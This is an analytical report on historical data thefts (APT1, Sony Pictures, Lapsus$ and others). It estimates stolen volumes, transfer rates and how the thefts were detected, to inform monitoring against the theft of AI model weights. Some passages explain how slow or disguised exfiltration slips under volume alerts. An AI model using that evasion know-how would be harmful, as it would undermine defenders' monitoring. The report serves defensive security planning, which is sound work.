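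Investigators sometimes find stolen archives on a relay server, a computer that spies rent or break into so that the data does not travel directly from the victim to them. Investigators can measure an archive's size, and its contents may identify the victim, but the server no longer holds data that the spies deleted and never held data that they sent by another route. This missing data can be most of what they stole, because a large group uses many servers. In two years, Mandiant counted at least 937 servers that one group used to control its victims' machines.

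Indictments can draw on seized servers and on intelligence that no private firm has. However, accused spies rarely stand trial in the country that charged them, so the figures usually go untested by a defence lawyer. Prosecutors also choose thefts they can prove, which may not be the largest.

In 2024, someone leaked internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese state hacking contractor, that listed data sets by size. A contractor knows far better than a victim what data it holds, but it also has a reason to exaggerate to customers, and its list may include data it bought or copied from elsewhere. The sizes are therefore claimed volumes, even though i-Soon never meant the public to see them. The sizes alone also don't show how fast the data was transferred or whether the victims noticed.

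A rival intelligence service may be able to observe a theft directly. According to the Washington Free Beacon, documents that Snowden took describe how the NSA tapped the networks of foreign intelligence services and took the data those services were collecting from others. Such access could give the most accurate count of what was stolen, but outsiders normally see only the agency's conclusion and cannot check how the agency reached it.

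### APT1, 2006–2013

Mandiant's 2013 report is still unusual in giving both a volume and a period for a state's theft. It covers a group the firm calls APT1, where APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. Mandiant identified the group as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. It recorded 1,905 logins to the group's servers, and in 97% of them the intruders used Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. The unit has its headquarters in the same part of the city. China's defence ministry had called accusations of this kind "unprofessional and groundless" in January 2013, but the volumes do not depend on who employed the intruders.

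The group usually got in with an email that appeared to come from a colleague. One message to Mandiant's staff used the name of the firm's chief executive. Once inside, the intruders collected blueprints, test results, business plans and executives' email, packed them into compressed archives and sent them out. They returned periodically for more.

Mandiant found 141 victims. The group kept its access for 356 days on average and for 1,764 days, nearly five years, in the longest case. The average covers 91 victims. In the other 50 cases, the intrusion was still going on or Mandiant could not see when it ended. The true average is probably longer, because the calculation leaves out ongoing intrusions and, as Mandiant points out, evidence of the first months is often lost.

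These figures measure how long the group had access, and it was not active every day. In the vast majority of cases, however, it kept stealing data for as long as it had access. Data transfer in espionage can therefore continue for nearly as long as the intrusion, unlike in the one-day Genea theft.

The largest theft that Mandiant measured was 6.5 terabytes from a single organisation over ten months, an average of about 21 gigabytes a day, or 2 megabits per second. Mandiant counted the compressed data, so these rates need no correction for compression. Data left the British Library at least 80 times faster.

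Mandiant writes that it "observed" this theft but does not explain how it measured the volume, so the figure could be logged or reconstructed. The victim may also have known about the intrusion for part of the ten months, since defenders sometimes leave an intruder in place to learn more, as OPM did in 2014.

The report's better-known total, "hundreds of terabytes" from all the victims, has much weaker support. The opening summary presents it as a fact, but the chapter on data theft says only that APT1 has "likely" stolen that much, an inference from the number of victims and the size of the largest theft. Even 200 terabytes would require an average of 1.4 terabytes per victim, more than a fifth of the largest theft. That is possible for a group with years of access, but Mandiant admits in the same chapter that it often could not estimate how much the group had taken.

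Mandiant reports that from 2008 the group spent two and a half years inside a wholesale company, reading the email of its chief executive and chief lawyer and copying an unknown number of files. In the same period, China negotiated a double-digit cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant concedes that this may be a coincidence. If the emails helped China negotiate, a few megabytes of them could have been worth more than terabytes of drawings.

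### What 2 megabits per second means for a threshold

APT1's largest theft averaged 21 gigabytes a day, and a line of one gigabit per second can carry 500 times as much. At a company that sends out 50 terabytes a day, an extra 21 gigabytes is 0.04% of the traffic, far less than the normal variation from one weekday to the next. An alarm on the company's total traffic that was sensitive enough to catch the theft would go off constantly.

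As with Medibank, a daily threshold might have caught the theft if the data left in bursts. This is plausible because the group packed data into archives and came back later to collect them. Weekly batches would have been about 150 gigabytes each. Mandiant does not break the theft down by day, so it is unclear whether the data left in bursts.

Slow thefts are easier to detect when traffic is added up over a longer period. Suppose a company raises an alert when any one server sends more than 500 gigabytes to outside addresses within 90 days. A theft from that server at APT1's average rate would trigger the alert on the 24th day. Stopping the theft then would have saved more than nine-tenths of the 6.5 terabytes. The rule works only on machines that normally send very little, and an intruder can get around it by using several servers, as with the weights in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's example.

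An intruder who knows the rule can also steal the data more slowly. Copying a one-terabyte model over 356 days, APT1's average stay, requires only 2.8 gigabytes a day, or 0.26 megabits per second. That comes to about 250 gigabytes in any 90 days, half the limit.

However, a thief of model weights has a deadline that a thief of blueprints may not have. If a developer replaces its best model every six months, a thief who takes a year to transfer it will end up with an outdated one. Transferring a terabyte within six months takes 0.5 megabits per second, a quarter of APT1's rate, so a spy could meet the deadline without being conspicuous. Transferring a ten-terabyte model in that time takes 5 megabits per second, which is faster than any rate Mandiant measured from one victim. Larger models and quicker replacement therefore both make slow theft harder.

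The destination of the traffic can also reveal such a theft. Organisations in China had registered 709 of the 849 internet addresses that hosted APT1's control servers. A company with no business in China could have treated any large transfer to a Chinese address as suspicious, however slow. But another 109 were in the United States, where most of the victims were, and traffic to these addresses would have looked domestic.

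### The US Navy contractor, 2018

In January and February 2018, hackers working for the Chinese government took 614 gigabytes of data from a company that did research for the US Navy's undersea warfare centre. The figure comes from unnamed American officials who spoke to the *Washington Post*. Defense News (2018), The Washington Times (2018) and DW repeated the newspaper's report, and *Chinese intelligence agency hack into U.S. Navy contractor*, an entry in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's catalogue of foreign interference, gives the same dates and volume, so these four accounts amount to one source.

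The source is still fairly good. Officials usually round their guesses, so 614 looks like a total from adding up files. They also had little reason to exaggerate a loss that embarrassed the Navy. It is unknown whether investigators counted the data that left the network or the data the intruders could reach.

The material included plans for Sea Dragon, a project to build a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, along with sensor data and information from submarine radio rooms. The contractor kept it on an unclassified network. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, officials described the data as highly sensitive but unclassified. If a supplier holds the Navy's information on weaker systems, a spy can steal it there without attacking the Navy's best-protected ones. An AI developer that lets another company host its model runs a similar risk with the weights.

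Averaged over the two months, the transfer rate was about 1 megabit per second, the same as in the Medibank theft. A Navy spokesman, Commander Bill Speaks, confirmed that contractors have to notify the government of such incidents, but that does not show who noticed this one or how.

### The F-35 designs

Accounts of Chinese espionage often mention terabytes of stolen data about Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter. The figure comes from a top-secret NSA presentation that Edward Snowden took and *Der Spiegel* published in January 2015. A university archive of the Snowden documents lists the presentation as *Chinese Exfiltrate Sensitive Military Technology*, three slides from 2011. The Japan Times (2015) quotes the volume as "many terabytes of data", including details of the aircraft's radar.

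The press soon reported this more precisely than the evidence allows. Silicon Republic reported that China had stolen 50 terabytes about the F-35. But iHLS's *China hacked U.S classified systems and stole F-35 data*, citing the Washington Free Beacon, gives more than 50 terabytes as the total stolen from American defence and government networks, including the F-35 data. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise took the slides' comparison with "five Libraries of Congress" to describe the whole operation.

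The two totals match if one Library of Congress is ten terabytes, a popular rule of thumb for the text of its books. This suggests somebody estimated the total in round numbers, or converted it into libraries to impress an audience. The NSA's slides were secret, so they were not meant to persuade the public. But according to the archive's description, they also set out plans for countering such attacks, and a large loss helps to justify a new programme.

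Dates are scarce too. Nextgov's *Chinese Cyber Spies Stole Australian and U.S. Fighter Jet Secrets* (2015) reports that the data is understood to have been taken during a major hack of Lockheed Martin in 2007. But the radar came from Northrop Grumman, so some of the designs may have been taken from elsewhere. Nobody can work out a transfer rate, because the volume is given only as "many terabytes" and the transfer window is unknown. The case still supports the conclusion that a state's spies were taking data on the scale of a present-day AI model nearly two decades ago.

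### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a suspected Chinese group, broke into telephone and internet companies. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine large American providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of politicians such as Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the number of companies affected in the hundreds. Both figures can be right because the lower one counts only large American providers.

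The main official account is an advisory that American agencies and their foreign partners issued in August 2025. According to CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, it draws on investigations in several countries up to July 2025 and describes intruders who seek persistent, long-term access. Doyle (2025) dates the activity to at least 2021, so it had lasted four years or more when the advisory appeared. The agencies write that this activity "overlaps" with what security firms call Salt Typhoon. The dates therefore describe a cluster of activity, and intruders may not have been inside any single company for that long.

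The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned that the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence identify its targets and follow their communications and movements around the world. No government appears to have published how many bytes were stolen.

Such records can be very small. If a thousand officials each made or received 10,000 calls and texts in a year, their records would fill half a gigabyte, at the 50 bytes per call or text assumed earlier for AT&T. A spy who wants to know whom those officials talk to doesn't need the records of a hundred million other customers.

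Intrusions through routers also make volume monitoring less effective. IC3's joint advisory *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) describes intruders who concentrate on telephone companies' large backbone routers, which direct traffic between networks. These routers carry so much data that a theft of several terabytes would hardly be noticeable. Many organisations also measure their traffic at routers, and an intruder who controls the router may be able to exclude the theft from the count. This is another reason to count bytes on separate equipment, as Jisc did for the British Library.

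It is also hard to judge where stolen data is going. A congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite government crackdowns, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*. One of their networks appeared in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, so a stolen file's next stop may be inside the victim's own country. The routing does not prove that the firm helped the hackers, since networks routinely carry traffic for strangers.

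T-Mobile, another American provider, found the intruders in 2024 by searching for suspicious activity for months. Its head of cybersecurity, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. SC Media credits the early discovery with sparing the company a widespread breach. Cutting a cable is a crude way to stop a transfer, but it does not rely on software that the intruder may have tampered with.

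### Bulgaria, 2021–2026

On 18 November 2026 Bulgaria disclosed that hackers had been inside its government networks for five years. The minister for digital transformation, Ivan Vassilev, said they had downloaded more than 130 gigabytes of documents, or 62 million pages, since 2021, according to The Straits Times' *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation* (2026). The material covered nearly every area of government, including cabinet work and letters between ministries. Vassilev believed several international groups were responsible but said no conclusive evidence tied them to a particular government. The case is included with the Chinese campaigns only for comparison, because a state may not have ordered it.

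Stealing 130 gigabytes over five years means copying an average of 71 megabytes a day, or about 0.007 megabits per second. A dial-up modem of the 1990s was eight times faster. At that average rate, copying a one-terabyte AI model would take 38 years. But the hackers may have worked faster, since a one-gigabit line could have carried all the data in 17 minutes. If several groups were involved, the average does not describe any one of them.

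The reported volume is probably a minimum. Mediapool's *Хакери имали 5 години достъп до държавни мрежи* (2026), a report from the minister's briefing, gives it as "at least" 130 gigabytes. A government that missed the hackers for years is also unlikely to have complete records of what they took in 2021.

The page count appears to have been converted from the data volume. It works out at about 477,000 pages per gigabyte, more than seven times the ratio the CIA used for Vault 7. That leaves only two kilobytes per page. A page of plain text can be that small, but a formatted letter or a scan is usually much larger. Either the 130 gigabytes were compressed archives or somebody divided the volume by the size of a page of plain text.

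Officials credited the discovery to a new national monitoring system, which detected suspicious activity in August 2026. Without it the intrusion would probably have stayed hidden indefinitely, according to *Държавата прекъсна най-продължителната известна кибершпионска операция срещу българската администрация*, from Bulgaria's Ministry of Innovation and Digital Transformation. The ministry blames the delay on older defences that did not work as one system. It has an interest in praising its new purchase, but the timing supports its account, since the intrusion went undiscovered for five years and was found soon after the system arrived. "Suspicious activity" could mean anything from an odd login to a large transfer, so it is impossible to tell whether measuring the volume of data transferred played any part.

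The government took about three months to respond in full. Investigators first established how far the hackers had got, then isolated the affected systems and cut the connection to the hackers' servers, and finally closed every unauthorised access route they had found. The ministry planned to watch the network closely for another 90 days in case the hackers returned. Three months of theft at 71 megabytes a day would come to about 6 gigabytes, compared with nearly two terabytes at APT1's rate of 21 gigabytes a day.

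### The campaigns nobody found

| Case | Volume | Duration | Average rate | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT1's largest theft | 6.5 TB, compressed | 10 months | 2 Mbit/s | Unclear, measured by Mandiant |
| US Navy contractor | 614 GB | Up to 2 months | At least 1 Mbit/s | Unclear |
| F-35 designs | "Many terabytes" | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear, recorded by the NSA |
| Salt Typhoon | None published | Since at least 2021 | Unknown | T-Mobile's staff, in its own network |
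| Bulgaria | At least 130 GB | About 5 years | 0.007 Mbit/s | New national monitoring system |

The table includes only campaigns that were discovered, and some thefts are more likely to be discovered than others. Suppose spies carry out 100 thefts of a terabyte each, half of them in one night and half over a year. If defenders find 40 of the fast thefts and five of the slow ones, nearly nine in ten published cases will be fast, even though only half of the thefts were. A company that set its detection thresholds by those cases would be preparing for fast thefts, although slow ones are more likely to go undetected.

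Reported durations are skewed in two directions. Longer intrusions give defenders more chances to notice them, so they may be overrepresented among those discovered. But undiscovered intrusions may still be going on, and the averages leave them out. It is hard to know which effect is larger. Mandiant had no end date for 50 victims, more than a third of its sample, which suggests that the second effect is not minor.

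The sample also depends on who investigates and reports thefts. Of APT1's 141 known victims, 115 were in the United States. Mandiant attributes this to the group's interest in English-speaking targets, which fits the army unit's demand for staff who know English. But Mandiant is an American firm that learned of many victims by working for them, and it acknowledges that the yearly rise in its count may partly reflect its own growth. Chinese authorities have accused American agencies of hacking, and the NSA's documents on tapping other services show that the United States also steals data in bulk. American firms and officials supply most of the published figures on the volume of stolen data, and they have less reason to measure American operations.

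Attackers' carelessness also makes thefts easier to discover. APT1's operators logged in to their servers from Shanghai almost every time, which let Mandiant connect thefts from dozens of companies. If a group changed its addresses and tools for each victim, the incidents would look unrelated, and many would be too small to investigate.

Despite these biases, the APT1 case shows that terabytes can leave an organisation over many months at a rate that hardly shows in its traffic, though the case may be unusual. The biases matter more when estimating the share of such thefts that monitoring catches, because that would require a count of the thefts that nobody noticed.

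## Sony Pictures, 2014

Unlike spies, who try to keep a theft secret, the people who broke into the Hollywood studio Sony Pictures Entertainment announced theirs on its employees' screens. They published less than a quarter of one terabyte. Many accounts put the loss at 100 terabytes, a figure that comes from the thieves, and the case is often cited as proof that terabytes can leave a company unnoticed.

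### The break-in and the attack

*Criminal Complaint* (2018), a sworn statement by the FBI agent Nathan Shields, gives the official dates. It supports charges against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who the FBI says worked for the North Korean government. On 25 September 2014 someone emailed a Sony employee a link to what looked like an advertising video but was almost certainly malware. Between 26 September and 6 October, Sony computers made contact seven times with a Chinese address written into the malware, six of those times through that employee's account.

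The thieves stole administrators' passwords, mapped the network and copied documents, then took the mailboxes of five executives. The newest message in one mailbox was from 23 November, according to Flashpoint's *A Breakdown and Analysis of the December 2014 Sony Hack*, so the copying continued almost until the attack.

When employees logged in on the morning of 24 November, their computers played gunfire sounds and showed a skeleton and a list of threats. The malware behind this display wiped 3,262 of the studio's 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers within an hour, according to *Sony Pictures*, Elkind's three-part investigation for *Fortune* (2015). The thieves claimed in the message to have all of Sony's internal data. In December they released nine batches of files and demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim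 Jong-un.

The attack came 60 days after the email, but according to some accounts the thieves had been inside for much longer. In December 2014 Flashpoint said the general consensus was about a year, and *Sony Pictures Entertainment Data Breach (2014)*, an encyclopedia entry (Issitt, 2021), says it may have been more than a year. Sony had certainly had other intruders, including unidentified attackers who reportedly took gigabytes of data several times a week in 2013, but no public evidence connects them to the 2014 group. That group scanned one of Sony's web servers on 22 September 2014 and was creating email accounts for phishing that month. It would hardly have needed to do either if it had already been inside for a year.

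### Where the 100 terabytes came from

The thieves gave at least three figures for the amount of data they took. They told Flashpoint soon after the attack that they had "over a dozen terabytes", and on 5 December they wrote of "tens of Terabytes". The figure of 100 terabytes came from another of their statements, according to Mitnick Security's *Sony Hack Was Not All That Sophisticated, Cybersecurity Experts Say*.

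The largest figure may describe the files the thieves could see. The message on Sony's screens linked to a long list of file names, and Sony confirmed to the FBI that the names matched files on its servers. In comments on a Krebs on Security (2014) article, one reader wrote that the listed files reportedly totaled 100 terabytes, and another put the number of names at about 16 million. The list proves that the thieves had access to the files, but they could have compiled it without copying any of them.

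The number of names allows a rough check. Flashpoint counted about 274,000 files, averaging 0.7 megabytes, in several of the released archives. Sixteen million files of that size would fill about 11 terabytes, which matches the other widely reported figure. The match may be a coincidence, because no published account explains where that figure came from. A studio's servers also hold video, so the average could quite possibly be 6 megabytes per file, which would make the total about 100 terabytes. Both calculations estimate how much data was on the servers, and the thieves may have taken only a small part of it.

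The press soon reported these estimates as facts. Business Insider's *9 Crazy Details About The Unprecedented Sony Hack* said the hackers had "released" an estimated 11 terabytes, and iTnews' *Sony hack* put the leak at well over 100 terabytes. *Security Community Debates Source of Sony Pictures Hack* (Lemos, 2014) mentioned the theft of "tens of terabytes" without citing a source.

The releases were far smaller. The sizes below come from Flashpoint's daily log:

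| December 2014 | Main contents | As downloaded | Unpacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personnel files | 24.9 GB | 26.4 GB |
| 3 | Passwords and server lists | 1.2 GB | Not given |
| 5 | Financial records and contracts | 107 GB | 162.1 GB |
| 8 | Two mailboxes | 2.8 GB | 7.3 GB |
| 10 | Anti-piracy and business documents | 5 GB | Not given |
| 10 | One mailbox | Not given | 3.8 GB |
| 13 | Business documents | Not given | 6.5 GB |
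| 14 | One mailbox | Not given | 5.5 GB |
| 16 | Two mailboxes | Not given | 1.9 GB |

The nine batches total about 220 gigabytes, using unpacked sizes where available. Five films also appeared on piracy sites. If each film was 5 gigabytes, the total would be 245 gigabytes, or about 0.25% of the amount claimed.

The published files show only the minimum amount stolen, since the thieves may have held back most of what they took. They had promised a larger release for Christmas. Sony then cancelled the film's cinema release, changed its mind and put the film online on 24 December, but Flashpoint had seen no new data when it wrote two days later. Thieves with another 99 terabytes would have had both more to publish and a motive to publish it, so the lack of new data counts slightly against the claim.

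Shields does not say how much data was stolen. He explains that the wiping destroyed the indexes that record where files are stored on a disk, which made it impossible to fully reconstruct what the thieves did. "Connection logs" still showed when the confidential data had left, though he does not give the dates. The logs may also have recorded the number of bytes transferred, as such logs often do, so the FBI or Sony may have a much better figure than any made public.

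The closest thing to an investigator's estimate comes from Vitor De Souza, a spokesman for FireEye, the security company that employed Sony's chief investigator. He told Elkind that a faster response might have limited the theft to one terabyte instead of, "say", ten. He was illustrating the value of a fast response, and his company sold products marketed as providing one, so the ten terabytes should not be treated as a measurement.

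### Whether 100 terabytes could have left unnoticed

Hector Monsegur, a former hacker, argued that nobody could take 100 terabytes in a matter of weeks and that it would need months or even years, according to The New American, a political magazine. The average rates suggest otherwise:

| Volume | Over 60 days | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 TB (the thieves' claim) | 154 Mbit/s | 25 Mbit/s |
| 11 TB (press figure) | 17 Mbit/s | 2.8 Mbit/s |
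| 220 GB (the nine batches) | 0.34 Mbit/s | 0.06 Mbit/s |

A single one-gigabit line could carry six times the largest of these rates, and Sony had 30 data centres. But 60 days overstates the time available, because the thieves could not have started copying at full speed within minutes of the first email. If all 100 terabytes left in the last three weeks, the average rate would be about 440 megabits per second, which is still possible but would use nearly half of a one-gigabit line day and night.

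Monsegur also argued that so much data would have overwhelmed North Korea's internet connection. But the thieves could have sent it to relay servers elsewhere, as APT1 did, and fetched only what they wanted.

Whether anyone would have noticed the theft depends on how much data a film studio normally sends out. If a finished film in cinema quality takes up 200 gigabytes, stealing 100 terabytes in 60 days would be like sending out eight extra films a day, at a studio that planned to release about 18 a year. A studio sends each film to many recipients and also makes television programmes, so this might not stand out in the whole company's traffic, but it should have stood out on a server that held contracts or personnel records. The 11 terabytes would be like one extra film a day over the same period. The nine published batches together would be like a single film, too little for an alarm on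 the studio's total traffic to reasonably catch.

A thief at a studio could also disguise the data as video. Fortra, a security company, describes attackers who split stolen data into encrypted files of equal size and upload them to video-sharing sites, where a large upload looks normal. The experts consulted for the same article generally agreed that the vast majority of companies had no means of spotting unusual traffic, however large. One suggested asking any IT department what its largest recent outgoing transfer was, and predicted that it would have no answer.

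### What Sony was watching

An audit by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, dated September 2014 and included in the stolen files, found that one firewall and 148 routers, switches and web servers at Sony Pictures had gone unmonitored for months. The gap began in autumn 2013, when Sony moved the studio's security monitoring from an outside contractor to a team at the studio's parent company. The auditors warned that the company might not detect incidents on these devices in time. It is unclear from Elkind's account of the audit whether the devices were still unmonitored in autumn 2014 or whether the stolen data passed through them.

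The team alerted the studio to 193 incidents over ten months. But the parent company's head of information security left in August 2014, a month before the break-in, and the studio had few internal barriers to stop an intruder who had got into its network. On 3 November, with the thieves already in the network, four visitors from the security firm Norse walked into the studio's unlocked information security office and found the computers logged in and nobody there. They waited for about 15 minutes. Norse had come to sell its services, so it had a reason to make the studio sound careless, but an entertainment lawyer who was with them gave a similar account.

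Sony maintained that no company could have done much better, citing Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, whom it had hired to investigate. Mandia wrote that standard antivirus software could not have detected the malware, and an FBI official told the Senate that it would probably have got past 90% of the defences in private industry. Flashpoint was unimpressed, because antivirus software recognises only known malware and small changes are enough to fool it. The argument is about how the thieves got in and is irrelevant to whether Sony could have seen the data leaving.

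Mandia said the thieves had patiently moved the data out in chunks over several weeks, from different Sony servers to various places around the world, and that the studio's routine transfers of giant files made the theft harder to spot. This is plausible, and Snowden's copying had escaped the NSA's alerts for a similar reason. But Sony was paying Mandia, released only a short written statement from him and refused to let *Fortune* interview him. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought it "astounding" that so much data had left unnoticed, because most corporate networks have software meant to raise an alarm when big files go to strange places at unusual times. His astonishment depends partly on the volume stolen, which nobody outside the investigation knew.

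### The argument that copying speed pointed to an insider

Some people concluded that the data was copied to a portable drive rather than sent over the network. Schneier on Security's *More Data on Attributing the Sony Attack* (2014) quoted an analysis by the website GotNews of the timestamps on some of the leaked files. GotNews calculated that someone had copied at least 182 gigabytes on the night of 21 November at the speed of a USB 2.0 connection, then common on portable drives, and inferred that an insider had plugged in such a drive. Schneier later added that many readers doubted this.

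They had good reason to, because a USB 2.0 drive manages perhaps 30 megabytes (240 megabits) per second in practice, and a one-gigabit line is four times as fast. Thieves later took the British Library's data over the internet at 160 megabits per second or more. The timestamp on a copied file also shows only when that copy was written. The thieves could have written it while staging the data inside Sony's network or while moving it between their own disks. If GotNews measured the staging, its result is compatible with Mandia's account of a transfer lasting weeks.

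Commentators made the same argument in 2017, claiming that a copying speed of 22 megabytes per second proved an insider had taken files from the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party. Errata Security (2017) accepted the measured speed but disagreed that it proved an insider was responsible. Its author had copied files at that speed between his own servers, and thought there were too many better explanations to settle on an insider.

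Norse argued on other grounds that laid-off employees had taken part, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014) reported that other specialists thought the thieves knew Sony's systems too well to be outsiders. The thieves could also have learned the systems during their two months of exploring them with administrators' passwords. Norse presented its case to the FBI on 29 December, and the FBI replied that it had no credible information implicating anyone but North Korea. Norse later accepted that North Koreans had carried out the attack, but maintained that former employees had given them some help.

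The connection logs are stronger evidence of how the data left than either the file times or the thieves' apparent knowledge. If the logs showed when the data left, at least some of it went over the network. An insider could still have taken more out on a drive, though Mandia found no evidence of that.

### How Sony found out

Sony's first warning came from the thieves, who emailed several executives on Friday 21 November, 57 days after the phishing email. They demanded money and threatened that Sony would be "bombarded as a whole", but did not mention stolen data. Sony learned of the theft the following Monday, when a message appeared on screens across the company.

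The published accounts mention no earlier alert about data leaving, so the discovery would have been the same whether the thieves had taken 220 gigabytes or 100 terabytes. Yet the connection logs had recorded the transfers, and investigators found them afterwards, as others later did at the British Library and Medibank. If the thieves had left on 23 November without wiping anything, someone at Sony would have had to notice those records unprompted to discover the theft.

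## Lapsus$ and the theft of source code in 2022

In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole source code, the text that engineers write to make software, from several of the world's largest technology companies. These companies guard their code as closely as an AI developer might guard its weights, and the thieves reached it by logging in as employees. Lapsus$ announced at least one theft while the download was still running, whereas Sony's thieves announced theirs after they had finished.

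### Who they were and how they got in

Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil, according to the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that studied major cyber incidents. Krebs on Security's *The Original APT* (2022) puts the core members' ages at 15 to 21. The group ran a public channel on the messaging service Telegram, where it named victims, advertised for corrupt employees and polled its followers on whom to attack next.

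The group bought stolen passwords, bribed staff and talked help desks into resetting accounts. It also sent employees repeated login requests until somebody approved one. Once inside, it looked for more passwords that employees had left in places such as chat messages and a spreadsheet. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that the attackers it studied mostly used well-known tools, and that researchers saw no use of previously unknown software flaws.

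Lapsus$ took data in a way that would have looked much like an employee downloading files from home. Microsoft (2022) reports that the group typically connected its own computer to the victim's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted link that employees use to work remotely, and downloaded files to that computer. It also chose internet addresses near the victim so that its location would not look odd. An alert on unusual destinations would probably have missed the transfer, but a limit on how much one account could download over the VPN might have caught it.

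It is unclear how much money the group had. Amit Yoran, the head of the security firm Tenable, told Congress that the group had broken into well-defended organisations with only $25,000. Yet one of its leaders had offered phone company employees up to $20,000 a week for inside help, according to Krebs on Security (2022). People who were harassing this leader, a teenager, claimed in an online profile that he had about $14 million in bitcoin. Bribes could also be small. A researcher told the Board that some shop staff accepted $500 to $1,000 to transfer a customer's phone number to a thief, who could then receive the customer's login codes.

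Money may not have been the group's main aim. According to Krebs on Security, leaked chats suggest that its leader had little interest in ransoms and was obsessed with stealing and leaking source code. The same chats show that the group broke into the phone company T-Mobile several times in March 2022 and took code there too.

### Nvidia and Samsung

| Victim | Claimed | Published | What the company confirmed | How it found out |
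|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1 TB | About 150 GB | Theft of employee credentials and some proprietary information | Not disclosed |
| Samsung | About 190 GB | About 190 GB | Theft of some Galaxy source code | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | Part of its source code | 37 GB | One compromised account and an interrupted intrusion | Threat intelligence, then the group's boast |

Nvidia, the chip designer, became aware on 23 February 2022 of an incident that had "impacted IT resources", according to its statement in TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach, proprietary data leaked online* (2022). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms company data was stolen in cyberattack last week* (2022) reported that Lapsus$ first took credit the next day, so Nvidia did not learn of the intrusion from the group's announcement. It may have noticed damage to its systems. Microsoft observed the group deleting victims'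 systems to trigger a crisis response, and the Board found that the damage usually came before the victim knew of the attack.

Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte from Nvidia and began by publishing 19 gigabytes, which included source code for Nvidia's graphics drivers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia confirms data was stolen in hack*. The Cyber Safety Review Board puts the total released at about 150 gigabytes, or 15% of the claim. The 850-gigabyte shortfall is only weak evidence that the group exaggerated, because extortionists hold back some data as a threat, and the group was still demanding that Nvidia remove a limit on using its graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency.

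Some of the most immediately useful files in the leak were small. Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach* lists more than 70,000 employee email addresses and hashed passwords, many of which others later cracked. At an assumed 100 bytes per entry, the list would take up about 7 megabytes. The leak also contained two of the digital certificates that Nvidia used to mark software as its own, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware.

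Security Affairs quoted Lapsus$ as saying that Nvidia had reached the group's machine and encrypted the stolen data. Lapsus$ said this was possible because it had to enrol the machine in Nvidia's device-management system to connect to the company's VPN. It added that it had a backup. The only source for this account is the thieves themselves. If it is true, Nvidia had identified the machine that held its data, but only after the thieves had made another copy.

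Lapsus$ released data allegedly stolen from Samsung less than a week after the first Nvidia release, according to *Hackers leak 190GB of alleged Samsung data, source code* (Dissent, 2022). The files reportedly included code for unlocking phones by fingerprint or face, starting up recent Samsung devices and checking users' accounts, along with confidential code from the chipmaker Qualcomm (PetaPixel, *Hackers Breached Samsung Security and Stole Galaxy Source Code*, 2022). After the weekend, Samsung confirmed that the breach involved some source code for its Galaxy devices, but said it involved no personal information about customers or employees. SC Media noted that Samsung did not blame Lapsus$ by name.

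The Samsung volume is more certain than the Nvidia one because the group put all the data online, where anybody could check it. How Samsung discovered the theft is less clear. Stuff's *Samsung confirms hacking group has stolen Galaxy source codes* (2022) quotes a company statement saying "We were recently made aware" of a breach. The phrase literally means that somebody told Samsung, possibly the thieves by posting the files, but companies use it for almost any kind of discovery.

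### Whether Microsoft detected the theft

On Sunday 20 March 2022, Lapsus$ posted a screenshot that appeared to show Microsoft's internal store of source code. The group published an archive on Monday night, according to AppleInsider's *Hackers leak 37GB of Microsoft source code*. Okemwa's *Hacker group Lapsus$ releases 37GB of alleged Microsoft source code* dates the screenshot to Monday and says the group soon deleted it.

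The archive was 9 gigabytes compressed and 37 gigabytes unpacked, and held code from more than 250 projects. The group said the archive included 90% of the code for the search engine Bing and 45% of the code for Bing Maps and for the voice assistant Cortana, according to TechRadar's *The Microsoft source code breach may be much bigger than we thought*. Security researchers who examined the files thought they were genuine.

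Microsoft said the group had compromised a single account, which gave it limited access. Microsoft's team was "already investigating the compromised account based on threat intelligence" when the group went public. The group's boast "escalated our action" and let the team interrupt the thieves mid-operation. According to Krebs on Security, a member of the group admitted on Telegram that the download had been cut off, which is consistent with the missing parts of Bing Maps and Cortana.

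By this description, Microsoft detected the compromised account before the boast but may not have detected the download. Threat intelligence usually means information about attackers, such as that a criminal is selling a particular password. Microsoft was already tracking this group's attacks on its customers, so it was better placed than most victims to receive such a warning. Microsoft does not explain what the information was or when it arrived. The account evidently still worked when the screenshot appeared. Microsoft may have been watching the intruder, as OPM did in 2014, but a team that knew the intruder was downloading source code would probably have closed the account at once.

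The interruption therefore counts mainly as external notification, which came from the thieves themselves. Microsoft had an interest in stressing that its investigation had already begun, but not in crediting the thieves with speeding up its response, so the second claim is easier to believe. The company does not mention an alert on outgoing volume, and 37 gigabytes would be a very small share of its total traffic.

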